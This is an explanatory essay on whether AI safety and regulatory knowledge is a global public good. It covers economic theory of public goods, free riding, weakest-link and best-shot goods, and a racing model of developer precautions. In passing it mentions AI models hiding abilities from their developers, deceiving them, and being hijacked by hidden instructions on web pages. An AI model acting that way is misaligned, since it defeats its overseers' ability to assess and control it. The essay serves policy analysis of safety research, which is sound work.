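# AI Safety Knowledge as a Global Public Good: The Case for Sharing Safeguards and Regulatory Lessons Across Borders

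## What it means to call AI safety knowledge a global public good

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Safety knowledge covers how these systems fail, how to test them, and how to build safeguards, which are the technical and organisational measures that prevent such harm. Regulatory knowledge is what governments have learned about which AI rules work, what they cost and how to enforce them. A few institutions and countries hold much of this expertise, and some of it sits inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

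Since 2016, and especially since 2024, researchers and international advisers have described AI safety as a "global public good". The practical claim is that countries and companies should share safety and regulatory knowledge across borders rather than keep it as a competitive advantage. In economics, "public good" is a technical term with a narrower meaning than "something good for the public", and people in AI policy have applied it to at least three different things. Whether the claim is true, and what it would commit anyone to, depends on which of these the speaker means.

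### Rivalry and excludability

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the provider can feasibly keep out people who have not paid. The two properties vary independently, so there are four types of good.

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: an AI chip. While it runs one company's job it cannot run another's, and the seller can turn a buyer away. | Common good: a published benchmark, that is, a fixed set of test questions. Anyone can train a model on the answers, and each developer who does so makes the scores less informative for everyone. |
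| **Non-rival** | Club good: a method for blocking dangerous requests that a developer keeps as a trade secret. | Public good: a published explanation of how a model failed and what fixed it. |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace jointly produced *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives examples from outside AI for each of the same four cells. An oil reserve is private, satellite networks and academic journals are club goods, and ocean fish stocks are a common good. A stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war are public goods. They are also global, because their benefits reach people in every country.

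A good can be privately owned without being rival. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) contrasts state regulation and community stewardship with a market view of AI, in which data, models and computing power are all private goods that people trade under property and contract. That label fits computing power, but a trained model is a file, and copying it takes nothing away from the original. Because property law still lets the owner exclude others from the file, a proprietary model is a club good on the economist's definition, as is most safety knowledge that a company keeps to itself.

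### The outcome, the knowledge and the technology

The claim that AI safety is a public good is easiest to defend when "AI safety" means an outcome, a world without AI catastrophes. If precautions prevent an AI-assisted pandemic, people in Bolivia are spared it as surely as people in California, whoever paid for the precautions. Nobody could have withheld that benefit from them, and one country's safety from the pandemic doesn't reduce another's.

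The claim that AI safety is non-excludable applies to harms that cross borders, and it weakens as the harm becomes more local. Blomquist and colleagues count bias and privacy violations among the harms that AI safety should prevent, and they write that safety measures naturally protect people outside the jurisdiction that created them. That is plausible for a system whose failure would spread across borders, but much less so for a hiring tool that one city has checked for discrimination, because the main beneficiaries are the people who apply for jobs there.

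The claim can also be about the knowledge that helps produce the outcome. Knowledge is non-rival almost by definition: a laboratory in Seoul can use a testing method from London without depriving London of it. But knowledge is excludable. A developer that finds a better way to detect deception in a model can publish the method, license it, patent it, show it to three partners or tell nobody. Blomquist and colleagues expect such restrictions to be temporary, since AI researchers have a tradition of open preprints and open-source code, and ideas also spread when staff change jobs or a second team makes the same discovery. Researchers could abandon that tradition, however, so whether a given piece of safety knowledge is public depends partly on whether its holder chooses to share it, a choice that is hard to reverse once the knowledge is published.

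To call AI safety knowledge a global public good is partly to describe it and partly to demand that it be shared. Blomquist and colleagues express the demand when they write that the framing would imply universally accessible knowledge and practices. But in their table of possible framings, they support non-excludability by stating that "knowledge can be openly accessed" and that technical standards "can be shared globally". Both statements are true, but neither shows non-excludability, because a good is non-excludable only if its holders could not withhold it even if they tried. The statements show that sharing is possible and easy, but a separate argument is needed to show that it is desirable.

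Even if AI safety is a public good, it does not follow that the knowledge used to achieve it must be shared. Eradicating a disease is a public good, yet a dose of vaccine is a private good and the recipe may be a club good while it is under patent. Blomquist and colleagues draw the same distinction for AI, separating the "core" good from the tools that help to provide it. They grant that the tools may be rival or excludable even where the core good is neither. An advocate of secrecy can accept this distinction and still maintain that some tools protect the world better when few people have them.

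Finally, the good may be AI technology itself, such as models that diagnose disease or forecast harvests, which everyone should be able to use. Whether it is rival or excludable depends on which part of the technology is meant. Anyone can copy a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but running it takes chips, which are rival. A model that a company offers only through its own servers is excludable because the company can block accounts. Governments can exclude people too, and Blomquist and colleagues point to the Biden administration's moves in January 2025 to restrict international transfers of AI technology as a challenge to the idea of AI as a global public good.

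These meanings can conflict. A government that fears misuse may consider preventing catastrophe a global public good and, for that reason, oppose the free spread of the most powerful models.

### Four kinds of knowledge

AI safety knowledge alone covers several things to share, which differ in who holds them and how easily the holder can withhold them.

Technical methods make a system safer or help people understand it, such as by training a model to resist manipulation, interpreting its internal workings, or shutting it down reliably. They best fit the textbook description of non-rival knowledge, but trade secrets or patents can keep others from using them. Some also make AI systems more capable, a problem Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox," which gives their holders another reason not to share them.

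Tests and their results need separate treatment from methods, and from each other. A test is a procedure for finding out, for example, whether a model will help someone attack a computer network. Publishing a test lets others use and criticise it, but also lets developers train their models to do well on it, which is why the table above lists the benchmark as a common good. When a developer or tester publishes a result, outsiders usually cannot check it without access to the model, so its value to them depends on how much they trust whoever ran the test.

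Incident records describe AI failures in actual use. The company and the people harmed are the first to know about a failure, and it becomes public if one of them, a journalist or an official reports it. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) puts documented incidents at about 400 in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, drawing on an incident monitor run by the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies. The near-twentyfold rise is hard to interpret because AI use and attention to its failures both grew enormously in those years, and the count leaves out incidents that nobody documented.

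Some regulatory lessons are public, but others tend to stay inside the government that learned them. Any government can read the risk management framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Singapore's governance framework for generative AI, or China's rules on labelling synthetic content. Other regulators would most like to know how many firms complied, what compliance cost them, and which clauses proved unenforceable, but this information is harder to find in such documents. Officials may withhold it for legal reasons or out of embarrassment, but probably just as often nobody has written it up.

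For all four kinds, having access to the knowledge is also different from being able to use it. Blomquist and colleagues note that the specialised staff and institutional capacity needed to apply safety practices may be rival and, for a time, excludable. For example, an engineer who spends a week auditing models in Paris cannot spend that week auditing models in Nairobi, even if both cities can freely download the audit manual.

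### Who has made the claim

AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the long-term prospects of AI, applied the idea of a global public good to an outcome it called "friendly AI". By this it meant a safe superintelligence (an AI far beyond human cognitive ability) deployed for the benefit of humanity. Its essay divided friendly AI into two problems, using a scheme from Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* that classifies global public goods by the kind of effort that supplies them. The technical problem of controlling such a system resembles asteroid defence, because one country or coalition could solve it for everyone. The problem of keeping governments from seizing the benefits for their own side resembles nuclear non-proliferation, because it requires every government to hold back.

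That split reveals a problem in how the essay classifies friendly AI. If a government could seize the benefits of superintelligence, then those benefits are excludable, and friendly AI counts as a public good only because the essay defines it as benefiting everyone. The absence of catastrophe is a public good without that stipulation. The essay also assumed that governments would lead the development of superintelligence, though it acknowledged that they were not doing so in 2016.

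The phrase spread in 2024, when four groups used it within three months. In July, Wang, Jia, Zhao and other Chinese researchers released the *AI Safety as Global Public Goods Working Report* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the report treats safety alongside reliability and fairness, and considers the public good to be governance capabilities: shared frameworks like those for aviation and nuclear safety, and lessons that countries can learn from each other's policies. Of the four texts, it comes closest to claiming that regulatory knowledge is a public good.

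In early September the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, convened in Venice. The participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton and the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield, according to the host's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the "global nature of these risks" makes it necessary to recognise safety as a global public good. This argument is about safety as an outcome, but Blomquist and colleagues read the statement as presenting safety protocols themselves as non-rival and non-excludable. Their reading goes further than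 the text, which uses neither term.

The Venice statement treated knowledge as one of the remedies. The scientists asked states to "carve out" safety as an area of academic and technical cooperation, separate from geostrategic competition over AI capabilities. They also proposed funds for independent safety research and for methods of verifying what developers and other states claim about their systems. They wanted these funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a report on the meeting by Gardels, who co-founded the institute where it took place, includes a version of the text that set the target at a third.

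Two weeks later, Bengio signed a declaration that used the phrase in a different sense. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded, 21 researchers and policy experts signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 22 September, after a meeting at the United Nations. Its third point, headed "Fostering AI as a global public good", uses the term for the technology itself and deals with AI systems that serve health, education and the UN's development goals. The first point covers shared research on safety and the fifth covers open science, but the signatories called neither a public good. Blomquist and colleagues class the declaration as a claim about scientific knowledge, which fits its overall message but not its third point.

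The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI applied the term to knowledge in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024). The body argued that pooling scientific knowledge works best at the global level, where it allows "joint investment in a global public good" and avoids fragmented and duplicate efforts. Its recommendations went well beyond safety, to standards, training and a fund for countries that lack AI capacity.

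Blomquist and fifteen co-authors reviewed these statements in March 2025. Their argument starts from a market failure in which developers pay for safety measures themselves while everyone benefits, so companies and countries are tempted to free-ride on one another's efforts. Calling safety a global public good gives governments a reason to coordinate and to spend public money. They then sort what is worth providing into levels. The technical level covers the safety and reliability of AI systems, along with evaluation tools, testing frameworks and protocols that people can share widely but must also maintain. The knowledge level covers scientific understanding, though they leave open whether this is a public good in its own right or a tool for producing one, as medical knowledge is for public health. The institutional level covers governance frameworks and incident-response procedures, which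 other countries can adapt without using them up.

They acknowledge that the framing has drawbacks. If safety is treated as a good for everyone, no one in particular may take responsibility for it, and the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems could use the idea of collective responsibility to avoid their own. Companies that expect to have to give away their safety research may do less of it. Poorer countries may suspect that safety requirements will slow their development. The worry about responsibility seems answerable, since the economic term describes who benefits from a good, not who should pay for it. Everyone benefits from asteroid defence, for example, but that doesn't mean every country needs a space programme. The worry is more serious in politics, where using the term as a slogan can obscure this distinction.

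The paper considers one alternative, presenting AI safety as a matter of national security, which would attract money and attention but would narrow the range of risks under discussion and make it harder to cooperate with other countries. It recommends no particular policy and ends with a research agenda. One question it leaves open there is how far the language of global public goods has ever driven collective action in any field, which matters a good deal for how useful the phrase is.

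### China's "international public good"

Chinese officials and state media use a similar expression for AI itself, not for AI safety. When 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presented this as a step towards making AI "an international public good that benefits all", and linked it to the demands of the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. In *江天骄:解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径*, a commentary from Fudan University on Xi Jinping's speech at the same event, Jiang (2026) explains that AI should be a public resource for common development, not an instrument of competition and monopoly for a few countries, and that the way to achieve this is through open-source code and wider sharing of technology.

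Neither the Chinese language nor a lack of interest in safety explains the difference. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), an account of the Venice meeting from an institute headed by one of the meeting's Chinese conveners, calls AI safety a "global public good" (全球公共产品), as the English statement does. The Chinese government has also issued two versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, and Jiang wants development and security to receive equal weight.

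But a country could act on either claim without acting on the other. It could fully honour the official phrase by releasing powerful models for anyone to download, yet publish no test results, incident records or account of how its own rules have worked. Or it could share all of that information with foreign regulators while keeping its best models, and the chips to run them, at home.

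## Why safety knowledge is undersupplied

Somebody has to pay to produce test results or incident records before a country can share them, and much of the benefit may go to people in other countries. Economists explain why this discourages spending by starting from a condition that Paul Samuelson published in 1954 for how much of a public good a society should supply.

### What each country leaves out

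The marginal benefit of a good is what one more unit is worth to somebody, and the marginal cost is what that unit costs to supply. One more unit of a public good benefits everyone at once, so the benefits add up. Supply is efficient at the quantity where

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

that is, where the marginal benefits of all n beneficiaries together equal the marginal cost. A country deciding alone stops earlier, where its own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, because it pays the whole bill and has no reason to count what others would gain.

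The economist James Buchanan's chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* applies the same formula to bread. Only the person who eats a loaf benefits from it, so every other term in the sum is zero, and the efficient amount is what the eater would have bought anyway. The larger the share of the benefit that goes to other people, the further private decisions fall short of the efficient amount.

Suppose a project to test whether AI models hide abilities from their developers costs 10 and gives each of five countries a benefit of 4. The total benefit is 20, but a country that funds the project alone loses 6. If all five split the cost equally, each pays 2 and gains 2 overall. But a country that refuses to pay while the other four fund the project gains the full 4. This is free riding, and if enough countries try it, the project never happens.

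The project needs at least three paying countries. Four would spend 2.50 each and three would spend 3.33 each, which is less than the 4 each gains. Two would have to spend 5 each, so they would give up. If three countries know that the other two have dropped out, each has a reason to stay, because leaving would end the project and forfeit its own small gain.

Scott Barrett, whose classification of public goods AI Impacts borrowed, discusses all-or-nothing goods in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). He thinks countries that can coordinate their contributions will probably supply such a good when no country's benefit covers the cost but their combined benefits do. His examples include CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states founded by treaty in 1953. He is less hopeful about goods that come in small increments,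 because each country can trim its contribution without stopping the work. National budgets for AI safety research are easy to trim in this way, although a single test may be all or nothing.

A government that weighs the cost of safety research only against the benefits to its own citizens will spend too little, even if it never considers what other governments are doing. Free riding makes the shortfall worse, because governments spend even less when they expect others to pay. Regulatory knowledge has the same problem. The first government to try a new audit rule suffers the consequences of its mistakes, while others can copy the version that works, so each would rather wait for another to go first.

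Within a country, the state can tax people to pay for public goods. No world body has that power, so countries must have their own reasons to keep an international agreement. Barrett argues that a country will keep it if the others threaten a punishment severe enough to deter cheating and are willing to carry it out. Such a threat is harder to make as the number of countries grows, because the usual punishment is to supply less of the good, which hurts all the countries that impose it.

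Two things make free-riding on safety knowledge easier to limit. Only a few countries host frontier developers, and a group of countries that shares safety knowledge can threaten to withhold it from a member that contributes nothing. But carrying out the threat could harm the group, because a country without the best safeguards may deploy systems whose failures cross its borders. The others might therefore hesitate to exclude it when the knowledge matters most.

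These arguments give a reason to expect undersupply, but they don't show how large it is. Summarising his result in *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure* (1955), Samuelson described the "fatal inability" of decentralised markets or voting to reach or even compute the optimum. One difficulty is that people gain by understating what a public good is worth to them if their answer determines their bill. Nobody can therefore infer the efficient amount of AI safety research from present spending, and a target such as the third of AI research budgets in one version of the Venice statement has to rest on judgement. Leaving a project unfunded is not always a failure either, because, as Barrett points out, supplying a good that costs more than it is worth to the whole world would make the world worse off.

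### Producing knowledge and disclosing it

The five-country example assumes that everyone gets the results once the project is paid for. In practice, the world may lack a safeguard because nobody paid to develop it, or because the company that developed it keeps it secret. More research money helps with the first problem but may not reduce secrecy.

The SARS outbreak shows how much damage secrecy can do when the knowledge already exists. Chinese authorities knew about the disease but kept it quiet, which, Barrett recounts, left other countries unable to defend themselves before it spread. International health rules at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. Apart from whatever consequences the authorities feared from the news, they had very little to lose by telling other governments.

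Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains why the two problems are hard to solve together. Once information exists and costs nothing to pass on, it is efficient to give it to everyone who can use it, because any price would exclude some people who would benefit. But if everyone can have the information free, nobody can recover the cost of discovering it by selling it. Patents and secrecy restore the incentive to do research by restricting the use of its results.

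To illustrate the conflict, suppose a company can develop a safeguard for 10. It earns 15 from customers who want a safer product if it keeps the method to itself, but only 6 if competitors have the method too. Publishing the method would be worth 30 to everyone else.

| | Company's net gain | Everyone else's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company develops the method and keeps it secret | 5 | 0 | 5 |
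| The company develops the method and publishes it | −4 | 30 | 26 |
| The company expects to have to publish and does no research | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the company has spent 10 developing the method, forcing it to publish would cost it 9 and give others 30. But a company that expects this rule would see that it will earn only 6 from a method that costs 10 to develop, so it won't start. The world then gets nothing from a duty to publish, when it would have gained 5 under secrecy.

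If the company were paid 9 to publish, it would be as well off as it would be under secrecy, and everyone else would still be 21 better off. Arrow thought an ideal system would separate the inventor's reward from any charge to users in this way, though someone would have to raise the money and decide which research deserves it. The price is also hard to set, because buyers can't tell what information is worth until they see it, and then they no longer need to buy it. A developer could partly get around this by letting a buyer attack a protected model without explaining how the protection works. The buyer would learn whether the safeguard held on that model, but not whether it would work on the buyer's own.

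The conflict is strongest for expensive methods that give a product an advantage over its competitors. It is weaker for university research, because academics build careers by publishing, and for work that a government has already paid for.

Incident records are different again because a company learns about many failures simply by running its service. Arrow observed that firms pick up some information this way, as a by-product of ordinary business. Requiring a company to disclose these failures would not take away the revenue that paid for their discovery. But a company that must publish every failure it finds has a reason to look less hard and do less voluntary testing, so disclosure could still reduce the supply of information. A disclosure rule therefore probably needs a matching duty to look for failures, or some protection for those who report them.

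In one respect, exclusive rights do more harm in safety than in ordinary invention. A patent that stops a manufacturer from using a cheaper process hurts the manufacturer and its customers, but a patent or trade secret that stops an AI developer from using a better safeguard may also hurt people who never bought anything from the developer or the rights holder. The harm is then greater than the developer's willingness to pay for a licence would suggest.

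Arrow also expected firms to underinvest in research because it is risky. Insuring researchers against failure would not solve this, because it would give them less reason to succeed. A large corporation can spread its risk over many projects, each small compared with its revenue. If that holds for AI safety, large developers are best placed to fund safeguards that might fail, but they also have commercial reasons to keep the successful ones secret.

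### When one actor pays for everyone

A small change to the five-country example removes the need for cooperation. If one country gains 12 from the project while the other four still gain 4 each, that country will pay the whole 10, because it comes out 2 ahead even if nobody else contributes. The other four each gain 4 without paying, which is more than the paying country's net gain of 2.

The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" when at least one member gains enough from a public good to supply it alone. Barrett puts polio vaccines in this category because their value to the United States alone exceeded the cost of developing them. Countries around the world later used the vaccines. A private American charity, the March of Dimes, paid for the research, so a country that gains enough to supply a public good alone can do so without its government paying.

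But a privileged country stops paying when a project costs more than it is worth to that country. Suppose a follow-up project to adapt the test to more languages also costs 10, and is worth 9 to the large country and 3 to each of the others. It is worth 21 in total, but no country funds it. The large country also chooses projects that suit its own needs. Barrett cites an estimate that 90 per cent of the disease burden affects the world's poorest people, yet only 10 per cent of global research funds went to that burden in 2000. AI safety could develop the same imbalance, with thorough tests for attacks on American banks and few for dangerous medical advice in Hausa. Blomquist and colleagues similarly suggest that a great power might supply safety standards that mainly serve its own interests and preserve its technological lead.

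The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output. If the damage from an AI catastrophe fell on countries in proportion to output, the United States would gain from funding a preventive project by itself whenever the project was worth more to the world than about four times its cost. For China, which produces roughly a sixth of world output, the threshold would be about six times. Neither country would fund the original five-country project on this basis, since it is worth only twice its cost. But much research into catastrophic risks costs little compared with the losses it might prevent, and both governments are probably in the privileged position for some of it.

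The eradication of smallpox shows that a country can fail to pay for a public good even when it would gain more than the good costs. According to figures in Barrett's chapter, eradication was worth about $150 million a year to the United States, while all international assistance to the campaign came to $98 million. The United States could have paid for all of that assistance and recovered the money within about a year of success. Yet voluntary contributions from governments were meagre, and the campaign nearly failed.

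Having two privileged countries does not necessarily help. If the United States and China would each pay for a project rather than go without it, each would still prefer the other to pay, so both may wait. Their rivalry in AI makes this worse. AI Impacts expected that governments leading the development of superintelligence would seriously try to solve the technical problem of controlling it, but only if they were not racing each other. A country outside the rivalry might be more willing to share what it finds, though few such countries have the systems or expertise to make the largest contributions.

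A leading company gains enough from only some kinds of safety research to fund them alone. One example is research on stopping hidden instructions on a web page from taking over the company's AI assistant. Customers will pay for an assistant that strangers can't hijack, so the company may recover the whole cost through sales. In an AI-assisted pandemic, however, the company's owners could lose at most their investment, plus whatever they personally suffer as members of the public, while the loss to the world could be many times larger. The company may still pay for research on preventing such a pandemic because its staff care about the outcome, because it fears regulation, or because the work is cheap. But its expected profit from prevention is a poor guide to what prevention is worth to the world.

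Even if one country or company pays for the research, whether it shares the results depends on how it benefits. If the large country gains 12 because the project makes its domestic systems safer, it can keep the findings to itself and lose nothing. If it gains 12 because the project protects it from failures of foreign systems, it benefits only if foreign developers have the findings and use them. Self-interest therefore gives a country more reason to share findings that protect it from other countries' accidents than findings that mainly improve its own products.

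### How contributions combine

The amount of a public good that everyone receives also depends on how separate contributions combine. Suppose three developers contribute 1, 2 and 6 units. For some goods, the world gets the sum, 9. For a weakest-link good, it gets only the smallest contribution, 1, and for a best-shot good, it gets the largest, 6. The table shows what happens when one developer adds one unit.

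| Contributions | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 6 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 2, 2 and 6 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| 1, 2 and 7 | 10 | 1 | 7 |

With a summation good, an extra unit from anyone raises the total by the same amount. With a weakest-link good, an extra unit helps only if it comes from the smallest contributor, and with a best-shot good, only if it comes from the largest. In both of these cases, extra effort by a developer in the middle adds nothing.

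These differences change the temptation to free-ride. If the good is a best-shot one and somebody else is already contributing 6, a developer can drop its own 2 without lowering the level for anyone. If the good depends on the weakest link, a cut by the smallest contributor lowers the level for everyone, itself included, and nobody else can make up the difference. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this in experiments where participants contributed in sequence. The results strongly supported the prediction that free riding is lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods. The paper offers this difference as one explanation of why people free-ride far less in practice than standard theory, which assumes contributions are summed, predicts.

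Weakest-link goods can be undersupplied even when participants have an incentive to contribute, because some may lack the means. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, since a single country with the disease could have undone everyone else's work. Barrett finds that coordination should have been enough to achieve it, except that some poor countries could not afford to eliminate the disease without help.

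Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A new alignment method looks like a best-shot good because developers can all adopt the best one available, and ten mediocre methods don't add up to one that works. The table in Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, which AI Impacts reproduces, lists knowledge in general under "single best effort". Blomquist and colleagues' AI examples of this type include advances in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification.

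The classification is open to doubt because research builds on earlier research, so the winning method may be the sum of many contributions. In Arrow's example, an inventor learns that one metal resists heat and then examines chemically related substances. The inventor is using the first discovery even if the final invention doesn't contain the first metal.

Uncertainty also makes duplicated effort less wasteful than it looks. If each team has a 20 per cent chance of finding a method that works, five independent teams have about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. Since funders can't know in advance which team will succeed, it makes sense to support several. However, the teams should try different approaches and publish their failures so that others don't repeat them.

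If alignment methods are best-shot goods, producing them does not require a treaty signed by every country, because one well-funded group could be enough. But sharing the result then matters more than for any other type of public good, because the other contributors have nothing of equal value to fall back on. The developer with the best method can deprive everyone else of it by not publishing.

**The security of model weights.** A thief who wants a copy of a model's weights needs to find only one place where they are poorly protected. The thief can then run the copy elsewhere, and stronger security at other companies no longer prevents its use. This makes the security of weights a weakest-link good. Barrett's table puts securing nuclear materials in the same category.

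Which organisations count as links in the chain is open to dispute. A small company whose models are years behind the frontier cannot leak a frontier model. The chain includes only the companies, contractors and data centres that hold weights of comparable capability, and it gets longer as more developers catch up. If one of them publishes such weights, the security of the rest does little to stop others from obtaining that level of capability. Thieves also have limited time and money, so protecting most of the targets may reduce the number of thefts even if one target stays weak, and overall security would then depend partly on the sum of everyone's efforts.

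For a weakest-link good, the developer with the best security has a selfish reason to help the one with the worst. In the example above, the developer contributing 6 gains nothing by moving to 7, but everybody gains if it shows the developer at 1 how to reach 2. Some security practices are unsuitable for publication, so this help may have to be private.

Developers also need to know how well the others protect their weights. A company that raises its security from level 2 to level 6 protects nobody from misuse of a comparable model that a thief can steal from a company at level 1. Barrett describes the same pattern in defence against bioterrorism. Each country gets only a fraction of the global benefit of prevention and can't count on others to stop an attack, so it is likely to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. Credible evidence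 about security at other companies could make prevention worth paying for, but this evidence would not be enough by itself at the highest security levels. A company will pay to keep competitors from stealing a valuable asset, but defending it against a foreign intelligence service may cost more than the company itself stands to lose.

Incident data comes closest to a simple sum of contributions, because each report of an AI failure adds to what investigators know. The country a report comes from hardly matters if it describes the same kind of failure. Investigators may easily see a pattern in five hundred reports that they could not see in five.

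But reports are imperfect substitutes for one another. The fiftieth account of a chatbot inventing a legal citation adds little, and people may learn more from one careful investigation of a near-disaster than from all fifty, which is closer to the best-shot pattern. If only one developer can see how its system failed, other developers' reports cannot replace its own. For dangers that spread quickly, the timing of the first report may matter more than the total number of reports, as it did with SARS.

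To the extent that the value of incident data depends on the total reported, each reporter has an incentive to leave the work to others. Barrett notes that this can become self-reinforcing when each extra unit is worth less than the last, because an increase in one country's supply then leads others to cut theirs. A company that sees a large public database may conclude that its own report won't make much difference. Reporting should therefore be easy enough to do routinely, or compulsory for the developers whose missing reports would matter most. It also needs common definitions, since adding up reports is of little use if countries define incidents differently.

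Shared definitions are hard to classify. Blomquist and colleagues treat the development of safety assessment standards as an aggregate effort, meaning that it depends on the sum of countries' contributions, and compare it with the control of ozone-depleting chemicals. Barrett's table puts standards such as those for measuring time in a separate category, coordination. Each country wants to follow the same coordination standard as the others, so an agreement needs little enforcement once enough countries have joined.

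Both classifications can be right, for different kinds of standard. If laboratories agree on how to score a test, each gains by using the agreed method because its results can then be compared with everyone else's, so the method spreads mostly through convenience. If they agree on how safe a model must be before its release, a developer can gain by releasing early or by moving to a country that never signed the agreement. That requirement needs someone to check that developers comply and to penalize those that don't.

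## Whether shared safety knowledge lowers risk in a race

Sharing more safety knowledge would lower risk if developers kept to their existing plans. But a developer that receives a better safeguard can release a more powerful system, or release it sooner, and run about as much risk as it accepted before. Economists call this response offsetting behaviour or risk compensation.

Suppose developers release five AI systems a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident. The expected number of accidents a year is 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. If shared safety knowledge halves the risk per release to 1 per cent, that number falls to 0.05, provided developers still release five systems. But if they respond to the lower risk by releasing 12 systems a year, the expected number is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, which is higher than before the knowledge was shared.

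Write N and p for the number of releases and the risk of each before sharing, and N′ and p′ for the same quantities afterwards. Sharing lowers expected accidents as long as

N′p′ < Np

that is, as long as releases grow by a smaller factor than the risk falls. Here the risk halves, so the break-even point is ten releases. With eight, expected accidents would be 0.08. Developers would have used up more than half of the possible benefit, but sharing would still have helped.

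The comparison is fair only if sharing caused the extra releases. If competition would have pushed developers to 12 releases anyway, those releases would have caused 0.24 expected accidents without the new knowledge, and sharing halved that. The benefit also disappears if developers respond by releasing systems whose failures do twice the damage, even if the number of releases stays at five.

Researchers have used formal models of technology races to try to work out how much developers would speed up, which arithmetic can't show. In these models, each competitor chooses its best response to the others.

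### A race to build the first system

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest of these models, in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is the winner's own s, and otherwise the AI causes a disaster.

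A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance:

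se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, teams take full precautions. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). Adding teams (increasing n) raises this probability because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from its own carelessness.

When each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses a level of precaution s = x/(en − e + 1), so stronger teams are more careful. When capabilities are public, the winner sets s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The narrower the lead, the less careful the winner is. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own precautions to s − Δ, which equals s(1 − e). Its expected payoff from winning would then be the same as from losing, so it has no reason to try.

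Setting µ to 1 in these formulas gives the following probabilities of disaster.

| | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Throughout the table, more teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely. More enmity always does, but extra teams lower the risk if capability matters much more than skimping on precautions and each team knows only its own strength. In that case only weak teams skimp, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

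Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. The paper's abstract is too strong in concluding that danger grows the more teams know about each other. In the two rows with lower enmity, a race is safer when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the main text.

### Cheaper precautions and safer carelessness

The teams in this model have no safeguards to share, but its equations are easy to extend to include them. Suppose a shared method halves how much precautions slow a team down, so that a team scores c − s/2. This score ranks the teams in the same order as 2c − s, so the method has the same effect as doubling µ. Raising µ always lowers risk in this model. For five teams with maximum enmity and no information, the probability of disaster falls from 80 to 60 per cent.

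Now suppose that precautions slow teams down as much as before, but the method halves the chance of disaster at any given level of precaution s, from 1 − s to (1 − s)/2. Without the method, two teams with enmity of 0.6 and no information would set s at 0.83 and run a 17 per cent risk. With it, they take no precautions and run a 50 per cent risk, because cutting corners helps them win as much as it did before but adds only half as much danger. For the five hostile teams, the same method reduces the risk from 80 to 50 per cent, because they were already taking so few precautions that they had little left to give up.

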